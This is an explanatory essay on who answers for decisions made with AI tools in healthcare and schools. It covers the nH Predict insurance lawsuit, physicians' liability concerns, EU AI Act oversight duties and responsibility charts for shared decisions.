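The tool's influence would depend on how free the coordinators were to depart from its estimate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, refers to internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's estimates. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. On a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. If the target was an average over many patients, it left more room for individual judgment but still gave coordinators a reason to refer patients who stayed longer than predicted.

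The "90% error rate" often attributed to nH Predict comes from the lawsuit, according to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry. The lawsuit alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. In 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true share of wrong denials could be far below 90%.

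Potter also reports that Medicare Advantage plans as a whole denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals, so roughly one denial in ten was reversed. That is bad even without the 90% figure. But these numbers cover all kinds of care, and most of the denials did not involve nH Predict.

### What the court has decided so far

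The lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the patients' claims in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract survived. The insurer wrote in its policy documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about members' care. The court can therefore examine whether the insurer kept that promise without deciding whether any patient needed more days of care.

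This makes the case an unusually direct test of who made a decision. The insurer could win if its doctors really made the decisions and lose if the tool made them in practice, even if many of the doctors' decisions were medically wrong and the tool was usually right.

The patients also complained about the appeals process, which has four levels, starting with two reviews by an independent organisation. They allege that when a patient won, the insurer soon issued another denial, which would make winning an appeal worth little. The court had to assume at that stage that the allegation was true, and it let the patients sue without finishing their appeals.

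In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the insurer to give the patients documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment (*Order*, 2026). The insurer must also hand over documents about how it evaluated and paid care coordinators, which could show how free they were to ignore the tool. It doesn't have to reveal the source code.

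The order cites a Senate investigation that found the insurer's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That is consistent with the patients' account, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the increase alone can't show that the tool caused it.

The court left the main question, whether nH Predict decides coverage, for later. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) says that in August 2026 the insurer asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. This matters because the patients argue, among other things, that they overpaid for their insurance. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to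 treat the case as a class action. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. A suit against Cigna concerns a different system, which allegedly let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one per second. If that is true, a doctor formally made each decision, but patients hardly benefited from the doctor's involvement.

### What doctors expect to answer for

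Doctors worry about liability long before a court gets involved. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians, from second-year residents to experienced clinicians. Each imagined being an attending physician setting a drug dose with help from colleagues and an AI tool. The interviewers asked about confidence and mistakes and avoided mentioning the law, but the physicians still raised legal worries.

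One physician, V7, said of prescribing, "it's still 100% on me." But V7 was much more comfortable prescribing a drug after talking to the patient's hormone specialist, or after recording that they had read a specialist's notes.

V7 could be right in both remarks, even though a doctor who is fully responsible can't pass any of that responsibility to a specialist. The prescription remains V7's decision, but consulting the specialist makes it a more careful one and leaves evidence of that care. A court would look for such evidence, so the consultation makes a finding of negligence less likely.

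Nobody knew whether an AI tool's advice would protect them in the same way. V6 thought specialist consultations had to be documented, but had no good plan for documenting decisions about AI recommendations, because of the "legal part". V5 worried about recording a rejected output. If V5 wrote that the output didn't match the guidelines, a lawyer might ask which guidelines, and how well V5 knew them.

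A recorded override therefore gives colleagues useful information about the patient, but the doctor who wrote it may see it as a statement that someone could use against them in court. V5 might reasonably write less than the next doctor needs to know.

The physicians also worried about how their colleagues would use the tool. V7 thought that nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have less training, might miss errors in its output. V4 wondered whether the head of a practice could trust everyone there "to still use their brain". When clinicians share a patient, a doctor may have to answer for a decision based on output that a colleague accepted without checking.

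Most of the physicians Mansi and Riedl interviewed said they would disregard the tool if its output conflicted with their own judgment, partly because following it might expose them to more liability. The tool would then be useless in the cases where it might catch a mistake. But ten interviews about an imaginary tool can't show how doctors would behave, and Mansi and Riedl call their findings formative. They also cite earlier research showing that doctors often misjudge their legal risk, yet change how they practise because of the risk they perceive.

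### How negligence and product law divide liability

An injured patient can try to sue the clinician, the hospital or the company that made the tool, but has to prove something different against each.

A clinician is negligent if their care falls short of what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the circumstances. Following an AI tool's wrong output can be negligent if a competent clinician would have noticed the mistake. Rejecting a correct output is harder to judge. Some legal scholars argue that it isn't automatically negligent, even if the tool is more accurate than the average clinician, because the legal test is whether the decision was reasonable for a clinician with that patient and that information.

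A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees, though many American hospital doctors are independent contractors. The hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by introducing a tool without testing it on its own patients or by giving one nurse too many alerts to handle. Duke developed Sepsis Watch itself, so a patient harmed there might have no outside developer to sue.

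Product law lets people sue a manufacturer over a defective design or inadequate warnings, often without proving that anyone was careless. In the United States, three things can get in the way:

- Courts have often doubted whether software is a product at all. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive says explicitly that it is.
- A maker of prescription drugs or medical devices can generally meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who then has to act on the warning. A developer might try to use the same rule.
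- Federal approval of the highest-risk medical devices can protect the manufacturer from some claims.

Each of these obstacles makes the clinician or the hospital an easier target.

A specialist who examines a colleague's patient owes that patient a duty of care. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to find such a duty when a doctor gives a colleague informal advice and never meets the patient. In that case, the doctor who asked for the advice remains responsible for the decision.

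The Minnesota Supreme Court went further in *Warren v. Dinter* (2019). A nurse practitioner at a clinic phoned a hospital about admitting a patient with signs of infection. By her account, the hospital doctor who took the call said the patient didn't need to be admitted. Three days later, the patient died of sepsis. The court held that a doctor can owe a duty to someone who isn't their patient when it is foreseeable that the person will rely on the doctor's professional judgment and be harmed if that judgment is careless. It left a jury to decide whether the hospital doctor had been careless.

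The case involved no AI, but it resembles a Sepsis Watch call, in which a nurse who suspects an infection phones a doctor who can refuse. It was also a placement decision, because the doctor effectively controlled admission. That control made it hard for him to argue that he had only advised a colleague.

In an older case, *Wickline v. State of California* (1986), a surgeon asked the state's public insurance programme to cover eight more days in hospital for a patient with complications after an operation. A doctor working for the programme allowed four. The patient's own doctors sent her home after those four days without asking for more, and she later lost her leg. A California appeal court held that the programme wasn't liable, because her doctors decided to discharge her and could have protested the shorter extension. It added that a payer could be liable if defects in its cost controls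 led to medically inappropriate decisions.

By that reasoning, a doctor in a nursing facility who thinks a patient needs more days of care should say so and help with an appeal. The *Lokken* ruling seems to leave that doctor more legally exposed, because it prevents the patients from using most state-law claims against their Medicare Advantage insurer but doesn't protect the doctor from an ordinary malpractice suit.

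### Where courts have ruled and where scholars are predicting

None of these older rulings covers what happens when a doctor follows or rejects an AI tool's output. In *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools for Healthcare Delivery*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) looked for American cases in which AI tools had affected patient care. They found 12 entries about lawsuits and 19 about other reported harms. None involved a claim against a physician for a decision made with an AI tool.

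Patients had to sue to get rid of a bad tool, and most of the lawsuits were against insurers that had denied claims or state governments that had cut people's benefits. In the state cases, judges often ordered the government to stop using the tool and go back to its earlier method. Insurers' tools generally stayed in use longer. After doctors complained, hospitals and companies withdrew most of the poorly performing tools made for physicians.

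The sample is small, and two of the lawsuits appear in it twice because they were in both of the databases that Mansi and Riedl searched. Such databases may also miss malpractice claims that end in private settlements, as they often do. The review therefore doesn't show that doctors are legally safe, but it means that confident statements about how courts will treat a doctor who overrides an AI tool are predictions.

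Some of the predictions concern harm that no one may have to pay for. The legal scholar Sundholm imagines a tool that detects eye disease better than most physicians and keeps learning. Its overall accuracy improves, but it gets worse at detecting one rare variant and misses it in a patient. A doctor who trusted such an accurate tool may not have been negligent, so the patient might get nothing under malpractice law.

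### Liability sinks and moral crumple zones

Many clinicians and researchers expect blame to fall on whoever is nearest to the patient. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, by a British group including Ibrahim Habli of the University of York, argues that the usual way of using AI in medicine reduces the clinician to a "sense check" on the tool. The clinician remains legally accountable for the decision and so bears liability for a recommendation from somebody else's system.

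Madeleine Clare Elish, one of the researchers who studied Sepsis Watch, had earlier described a similar problem in aviation and nuclear power. She uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

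The two ideas overlap, but a moral crumple zone doesn't require a lawsuit. The nurse who waited an hour before calling about a red card might never appear in court. Colleagues could still blame her, although she couldn't have ordered the antibiotics herself. A family may also be angry at the nursing facility that hands them the insurer's notice.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2026) argues that requiring a clinician to approve AI outputs shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and can't be relied on to protect patients. The requirement assumes that busy clinicians can catch the errors of systems they can't inspect while also looking after patients. Regulators in the United States and Europe, and the World Health Organization, recommend this arrangement.

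In one example, a doctor examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts the output, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, the doctor has to document why and reassure the patient, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

This could distort decisions. Suppose 100 doctors each see one such patient, and two of the patients have cancer. If all the doctors accept the output, 98 patients have a biopsy they didn't need, and probably none of them sues. If all the doctors override it, two patients are diagnosed late and have a record that their doctor dismissed a warning. Ordering the biopsy is therefore safer for each doctor, whether or not it is best for the 100 patients.

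However, the physicians in Mansi and Riedl's interviews mostly expected trouble if they followed the tool against their own judgment, so they planned to ignore it. Fear of liability could make doctors defer to a tool too much or too little, depending on which mistake they expect a court to punish. A missed cancer is a familiar reason for a lawsuit, while a doctor who sets a dose by the usual guidelines has an easy defence. In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) also see a risk that clinicians will stop using tools that don't work for them.

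The liability sink argument is strongest where clinicians have little time, can't check the output and face a penalty for disagreeing with it. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, says that time pressure and automation bias often reduce human oversight to cursory approval. The argument is weaker for the emergency doctor at Duke, who can examine the patient, order a blood test and decide against treatment, and so has more control over the decision than anyone else.

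The argument is still untested as an account of what courts do, since Mansi and Riedl found no claims of this kind. But the incentive it describes already exists. A developer that can rely on a clinician's signature has less reason to spend money on preventing errors.

### Should liability depend on how much the AI contributed?

Several legal scholars want clinicians, developers, hospitals and others to share liability. Smith and colleagues' moral argument supports including developers, but a court would also need a way to set each party's share. One option is to increase the developer's share with the AI's contribution to the decision.

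Dividing liability by contribution works best with one clinician and a tool that effectively decides alone. The American Medical Association said in 2019 that clinicians shouldn't bear full liability when they use an autonomous AI tool to make a diagnosis they aren't comfortable making themselves. If a family doctor uses a tool to detect an eye disease that only an eye specialist could recognise, the tool contributes nearly everything to the diagnosis, so it seems fair for the developer to bear most of the liability.

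It works much less well when several clinicians act. Suppose a hospital buys a tool like Sepsis Watch, and it gives a woman with an unusual form of sepsis a yellow card, meaning low risk. Three people then make decisions about her:

1. The nurse reads only the records of patients with black and red cards, so she never looks at this one.
2. The emergency doctor examines the woman and suspects a virus. Nobody has phoned about sepsis, which he finds mildly reassuring, and he admits her to an ordinary ward.
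3. The ward doctor sees no note about sepsis and assumes that the emergency department has ruled it out.

The nurse relied entirely on the tool, the emergency doctor gave it little weight, and the ward doctor may not know it exists, so no single percentage describes how much the AI contributed.

A court could still choose a figure for the AI's contribution, such as 40%, and divide the other 60% equally among the clinicians. The ward doctor would then bear as much responsibility as the emergency doctor, who had the best chance to recognise the sepsis. To divide responsibility more fairly, the court would have to ask what each clinician knew, what they could have done and what their job required. Those are the ordinary questions in a negligence case, and once the court has answered them, the size of the AI's contribution adds little.

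A large contribution can also be blameless. If the tool correctly shows a black card and the doctor ignores the nurse's call, the AI started the process, but there is no reason for its developer to pay. Liability should therefore depend on whether the tool was defective or the developer careless. The size of the tool's role can help show how much harm a defect caused.

### The case for one accountable clinician

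Some people think one clinician should remain accountable for each decision, however many people and tools contribute to it. Medical Protection, which defends doctors and dentists in legal disputes, notes that most current AI frameworks, including its own, require a clinician to sign off the tool's outputs.

A patient with six doctors needs to know whom to ask. Someone also has to combine the specialists' advice, the tool's output and the patient's wishes, which may conflict. If everyone is equally accountable for this, each may wait for another to do it. Duke's designers had the attending doctor confirm every case before treatment and avoided creating a separate sepsis team to manage patients alongside the emergency staff, so the nurse always knows whom to call.

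Supporters can also point out that doctors already answer for decisions based on things they can't inspect. Few doctors could explain how a laboratory analyser works, but they still have to act sensibly on its results. V3, another physician Mansi and Riedl interviewed, relied on a clinical reference service without checking who wrote its articles.

This comparison is limited because other people check laboratories before a doctor sees a result. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, says that regulators, accreditation bodies and hospitals can each help govern medical AI, but that much of this work falls to the individual clinician. A doctor can reasonably answer for how they used a result if someone else is responsible for the machine that produced it.

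Making one person accountable may not make that person more careful. When Liu and Wu told physicians that they were fully responsible for a diagnosis, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. The best reason for having one accountable clinician is therefore to make clear who must decide and explain. That clinician doesn't also have to pay compensation for everyone's mistakes. Duke's emergency doctor could explain to a family why treatment started late, while the hospital compensates the family because it gave the nurse too many patients to watch.

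The arrangement also needs a rule for handovers. The emergency doctor is no longer the right person to be in charge once the patient is on a ward, and the ward doctor can take over properly only after learning what is still unfinished. The nurse's note is meant to provide this information. If the nurse doesn't write one, each doctor may believe the other is in charge of the remaining treatment.

In the nursing facility, no single clinician can fill the role. The facility's doctor knows the patient but can't make the insurer pay, and the insurer's medical director can end the payments but doesn't treat the patient. Making the facility's doctor accountable for the whole decision would make that doctor the liability sink that critics fear. Lokken's family needed his own doctor to explain why he needed more rehabilitation, and the insurer's doctor to explain why the insurer would stop paying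 after 19 days.

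## How can a workflow make clear who decides, who advises and who must be told?

Hospitals and schools can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing, before any case comes up, who will decide, who will advise and who must be told. European law will soon require organisations that use certain AI tools to put suitable people in charge of overseeing those tools, but it leaves most of the workflow to each organisation.

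### The oversight duty in European law

The main requirements of the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the most relevant requirement here, that an organisation using such a system must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The 2026 amendments kept this wording, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

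Authority is probably the hardest of these to provide. Under the Act, overseers should be able to disregard or reverse an output. A counsellor who has taken a course on the tool but needs the deputy head's permission for every override lacks that authority.

The computer science placement clearly falls under these rules. The high-risk examples in the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* include tools that recommend to educators whether a student belongs in beginner, intermediate or advanced classes, and tools that recommend placements for students with special educational needs. But a tool that recommends courses only to students, based on the interests and goals they enter, is not high-risk. The same recommendation can therefore trigger the duty if it goes to the counsellor but not if it goes only to the girl.

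Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a tool's classification depends on its intended purpose, regardless of human involvement, so a developer can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems just by having a counsellor make the final choice. Tools that do only narrow or preparatory work, such as suggesting questions for a teacher to ask, are exempt unless they build profiles of individuals. The guidelines are a draft and won't be binding even when final.

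Medical tools mostly come under the Act by another route. According to the European Commission, an AI system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that must pass an outside assessment under EU product law. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, gives medical devices as an example, and software that recommends drug doses will often count as a medical device.

Neither the school nor the hospital has to comply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as course placement, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers did this partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*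 (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

Some organisations will have even longer. The Act will apply to a tool already on the market before these dates only once its design changes significantly. The exception is tools meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A private school could therefore keep using an unchanged placement tool indefinitely without taking on the duty.

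The date for hospitals may change again. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the association of German TÜV testing companies warns that a reform of medical device law could take these devices out of the AI Act. Its members are paid to test such products, so they have a stake in the outcome.

Even once it applies, the duty will leave much of a shared decision unsettled, because it concerns only oversight of the tool. A hospital could train the ward doctor to oversee the tool and still have no rule about who tells the kidney specialist, who may never open it. Organisations must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them, but only for the listed uses. The girl's family would have to be told about the placement tool, but a patient whose dose came from a medical device might not be.

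The organisation must keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months. If the school places the girl in June and her parents complain in January, the school may already have deleted the log, which might never have contained the teacher's opinion.

### When a score is already a decision

An organisation may think it is making a decision that, in law, the company supplying the score has already made. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit-scoring company involved. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions about people, but SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and its customers made the decisions.

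Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, lists three conditions for the restriction to apply: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA clearly produced its scores automatically, so the main question was whether a score counted as a decision.

The court held that SCHUFA's credit score can itself count as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judgment as saying that treating only the bank's act as the decision would leave a "lacuna in legal protection". The bank usually couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA could have replied that it hadn't decided anything. The director at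 Centennial College who owned the project but not "the mathematics" was in much the same position as the bank.

The case was about credit, so how it applies to schools and hospitals is less certain and would depend on the facts. Suppose an outside company's tool recommends the introductory course for 100 students, and the counsellor places 97 of them there. The counsellor appears to draw strongly on the tool. But if the teachers had written down their own views before anyone saw the output, and had chosen the introductory course for 94 of the same 100, the counsellor could show that most of the placements had independent support.

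Without the teachers' notes, it would be hard to tell a careful counsellor from one who approves everything. A school that buys such a tool should also agree in advance with the company on who will explain scores to families.

### Charts that name who does what

Managers often use a responsibility chart to record who does what. The best-known kind is the RACI chart, which lists the steps of a job and gives people one of four roles in each:

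- *Responsible* people do the work.
- The *accountable* person answers for the work, and each step should have only one.
- *Consulted* people give their views before the step is finished.
- *Informed* people hear about it afterwards.

These labels can be confusing. "Responsible" here means only having the task, which is one of the word's five senses in the school example. "Accountable" usually means having both the right to approve the work and the duty to explain it, but different people may hold that right and that duty, as in the nursing facilities.

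A basic RACI chart also doesn't cover when to consult the teacher, what happens if she and the counsellor disagree, or who can reverse the decision later. The school could consult her the day after the timetable closes and still claim to have followed the chart.

The chart below adds this information for the computer science placement. It is an illustration that a school would need to adapt.

| Step | When | Who does it | Who answers for it | Who gives a view first | Who hears about it |
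|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down a suggested course for each student, with a reason | Week 1, before anyone sees the output | Teacher | Deputy head | Student | Nobody yet |
| 2. Open the output and compare it with the teacher's view | Week 2 | Counsellor | Counsellor | – | Teacher |
| 3. Decide on the course | Week 3 | Counsellor | Counsellor | Teacher, student and family | Teacher, the same day |
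| 4. Settle a disagreement, if the teacher objects within two days | Within three more school days | Deputy head | Deputy head | Teacher, counsellor and student | Teacher and counsellor |
| 5. Log the output, each person's view, the decision, the reasons and the times | At every step | Whoever takes the step | Deputy head | – | Teacher and counsellor can read the log |
| 6. Explain the decision, the use of an AI tool and the right to appeal | Week 5 | Counsellor | Counsellor | – | Student and family |
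| 7. Hear an appeal | Within ten school days | Principal | Principal | Family, student, teacher and counsellor | Everyone involved |

The teacher does the writing in step 1, but the deputy head is accountable for the step because the deputy head controls how much time teachers have for it. The principal stays out of the decision unless the family appeals, so that the family can go to someone who hasn't already taken a side.

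The teacher can object to the placement but can't veto it, because if two people had to approve it, neither could guarantee a student a place. The tool has no row of its own because it can't be held responsible for the tasks it performs.

### One disputed student

In week 1, the teacher suggests the intermediate course for the girl who writes games at home, and gives the games as the reason. In week 2, the counsellor opens the AI tool's output, which recommends the introductory course because of her test scores, and shows it to the teacher.

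The counsellor also knows, unlike the teacher, that the girl's maths grades have been falling since Christmas. The intermediate course has a lot of homework, which worries her parents. The girl wants to take it but is nervous. The counsellor chooses the introductory course and tells the teacher that afternoon.

The teacher objects the next day. The deputy head asks the teacher and the counsellor what would change their minds. The counsellor wants evidence that the girl can finish long pieces of work, and the teacher wants evidence that her trouble with maths affects her programming. The girl brings in two finished games and explains how they work. The deputy head places her in the intermediate course, with a review after four weeks, and logs the reason.

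The counsellor explains all this to the parents, including that the AI tool had recommended the other course. They appeal. The principal reads the log, talks to the family and the teacher, and keeps the placement but moves the review to the end of the second week.

This may still be the wrong course for her, but if she struggles, the school will know who decided, on what evidence, and when the decision is due for review. The teacher's note also meant that somebody who knew her had considered her case, which didn't happen when the busy counsellor proposed a list and the deputy head signed it.

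Most students would need only steps 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. The chart could help these students too, because the teacher would hear about a course change before arranging a tutor for the wrong course.

### When a dose can't wait

A hospital can't use this procedure for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing. Suppose an AI tool recommends a dose of a drug to raise it, and the doctor at the bedside has a few minutes to decide. That doctor has to decide alone, so the hospital must do most of the other steps before or after the decision.

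Consultation can take place months earlier. The hospital's kidney specialists, pharmacists and intensive care doctors could agree on a dose range for patients like this one, and on when a doctor may go outside it. The bedside doctor should see the output alongside the patient's current orders, without having to write down an independent opinion first.

There is also no time to refer a disagreement to a superior. A nurse who notices a specific danger, such as the wrong weight in the record, should be able to stop the dose until the doctor has checked. If the nurse would only have chosen a slightly lower dose, they should say so but let the doctor proceed.

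The system can log the AI tool's output, the dose and the time automatically, and the doctor can add the reason once the patient is stable. Anyone else who might change the patient's drugs needs to know immediately. An appeal can't undo a dose, so the workflow relies instead on a later review and the next doctor's right to change the order.

The hospital must also name a substitute, because the doctor may be busy with another emergency, as sometimes happened at Duke. A school counsellor's absence for a day usually harms no one, but on a ward, the chart should list whom to call if the first doctor doesn't answer within a few minutes.

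### What the tool's screen can add

People are unlikely to look up a chart during a busy shift, so the tool should display the parts they need. The most useful part is probably a list of what colleagues have done, or are about to do, in response to the same output. The emergency department's visual aid provides some evidence that this kind of display helps, at least with duplicate test orders.

The tool could also show who is dealing with each alert. The ward doctor would click "I'll handle this", and the kidney specialist would see the doctor's name before writing her own order. The claim should expire after a while or pass to a colleague at the end of the shift, because a doctor who has gone home might otherwise still appear to be in charge. Stanford and Georgia State both direct alerts to particular people, but the separate effect of doing this is unknown.

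When the counsellor's choice differs from the teacher's recorded view, the workflow could show a prompt with the teacher's name and reason. The closest tested example is Liu and Wu's reminders, but those appeared when physicians disagreed with an AI, not with a colleague.

Chung, Xu and Pollack (2026), in *Rethinking Health Agents*, propose an AI system that mediates between a patient, a carer and a clinician. They criticise existing health tools for mostly serving one person at a time or passing information from one person to another. Their system would point out where the three have different facts, assumptions or priorities, while leaving the decision to people.

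In a fictional example, a doctor recommends a strict low-salt diet to Alex, a 16-year-old with chronic kidney disease, and Alex and his parent agree. The parent asks a chatbot for meal plans, but they don't suit the family's budget, tastes or school schedule. Alex eats crisps after sports practice and fast food with classmates, and the lapses are played down at home. By the next appointment, he has followed the diet only some of the time. The doctor wants to protect his kidneys, the parent wants him to be safe, and Alex wants a normal life, but they never discussed these priorities at the clinic.

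Chung and colleagues base their design on research into how teams keep track of a situation. Team members have to notice the relevant facts, understand what they mean and anticipate what will happen next. Before an appointment, the system would help Alex log meals and note when the diet was hardest to follow. During the appointment, it would show everyone the same summary and project how his blood pressure might change if he followed the diet strictly or less strictly.

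A kidney specialist and a dietitian checked that the story was realistic, but Chung and colleagues did not test the system with users. They leave open whether it would reduce or worsen tension between people. If Alex's parent and doctor can see every meal he logs, he has a reason to leave out the crisps. If he did, the shared summary would mislead everyone.

When two doctors change the same dose, a mediator may be unnecessary because ordinary software can compare the two orders. A language model could be more useful when two people's plans conflict. The counsellor's course change and the teacher's email about a tutor may be in separate systems, with nothing that simple software could match. The model could detect that both concern the same boy and alert the counsellor, who would have to reply.

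AI can also help people discuss the rules before a particular student's case comes up. *Deliberating with AI* (Zhang, Walker and colleagues, 2023) aimed to improve human decisions about graduate admissions rather than automate them. Faculty and students built models from past admissions data, chose which information to include, and used the results to discuss how the university should decide in future. A school could discuss its cut-off for the intermediate course in the same way. Unlike Alex's mediator, this tool had real users, but a case study of their discussions can't show that later admissions were fairer.

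### Why a clear chart may not be enough

A person named on an organisational chart as responsible for oversight may lack the training, time or authority to disagree with the AI tool. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to such a chart and assume that it satisfies the AI Act's oversight duty.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the EU's code requires companies that make general-purpose AI models to divide up four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Companies must also give the people who hold these responsibilities appropriate staff, money, information and computing power.

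The code covers AI developers, but a school could use the same idea by adding a column to its chart that lists what each person needs in order to do the job, including enough time.

Consultation also takes time. A ten-minute conversation about each of 300 students would take 50 hours. If teachers instead spend one minute writing a note on each student, that takes five hours. If the notes differ from the tool's output for 40 students and staff discuss only those, the conversations take another 6 hours and 40 minutes, for a total of less than 12 hours. But if the teacher and the tool make the same mistake about a student, nobody will discuss that student.

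Prompts may lose their effect as people get used to them. With the same numbers, prompting only at disagreements instead of on every output would reduce the number of prompts from 300 to 40. The school could reduce it further by leaving out choices that are easy to reverse. It should also check whether staff still reconsider as often after six months as they did in the first few weeks.

Staff will sometimes depart from even a well-designed chart, as Stanford's doctors did when they skipped the form. Some departures are dangerous, but others are sensible responses to something the designers overlooked. If managers punish all of them, staff will learn to produce records that match the chart, whatever they do.

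When people depart from the chart, it would be better to ask why, then either change the chart or remove whatever stops them from following it. The AI Act allows this by letting organisations arrange their own staff and activities to carry out the oversight.

### Measuring whether people know who decides

The simplest check is to ask each participant separately who decided on a particular student's course and who could change it today. Suppose the school asks five people. Three name the counsellor, which matches the chart, and two name the deputy head. Sixty per cent are right, but only four of the ten possible pairs agree. Agreement matters because people are more likely to counteract one another when they have different ideas about who is in charge. The school needs to measure accuracy too, since five people who all wrongly named the deputy head would agree perfectly.

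The questions have to be specific. If the school asks "Who is responsible for placement?", one person may name whoever fills in the form and another may name whoever gets the blame. Even the coders in Shi and colleagues' audit often disagreed about who had authority.

A hospital can also count conflicting actions, such as two doctors changing the same drug within 24 hours in response to the same alert. If its records contain 12 such pairs in 2,000 patient-days, the rate is 6 per 1,000 patient-days. If a pharmacist reviews them and finds that five were deliberate, the rate of unintended conflicts is 3.5 per 1,000. The hospital should count these from drug orders rather than voluntary reports, which may rise just because staff start paying attention to the problem. A school could count students for whom two members of staff have made incompatible plans.

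Another useful measure is how long an alert goes without an owner. An average can look good even if a few patients wait for hours, so the hospital should examine the longest delays individually. It could also phone a sample of the people who should have heard about a decision and ask what they know without looking it up.

An organisation could check whether the people named as deciders have real authority by asking them how often in the past month they wanted to override the tool but felt unable to. Someone other than their manager should ask, because staff might not answer their own manager honestly.

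A school could do well on most of these measures even if the counsellor decided everything without listening to anyone. It should therefore also count how often a teacher's note changes the counsellor's mind. If this never happens in 300 placements, the counsellor either agrees with the teachers unusually often or isn't reading their notes.
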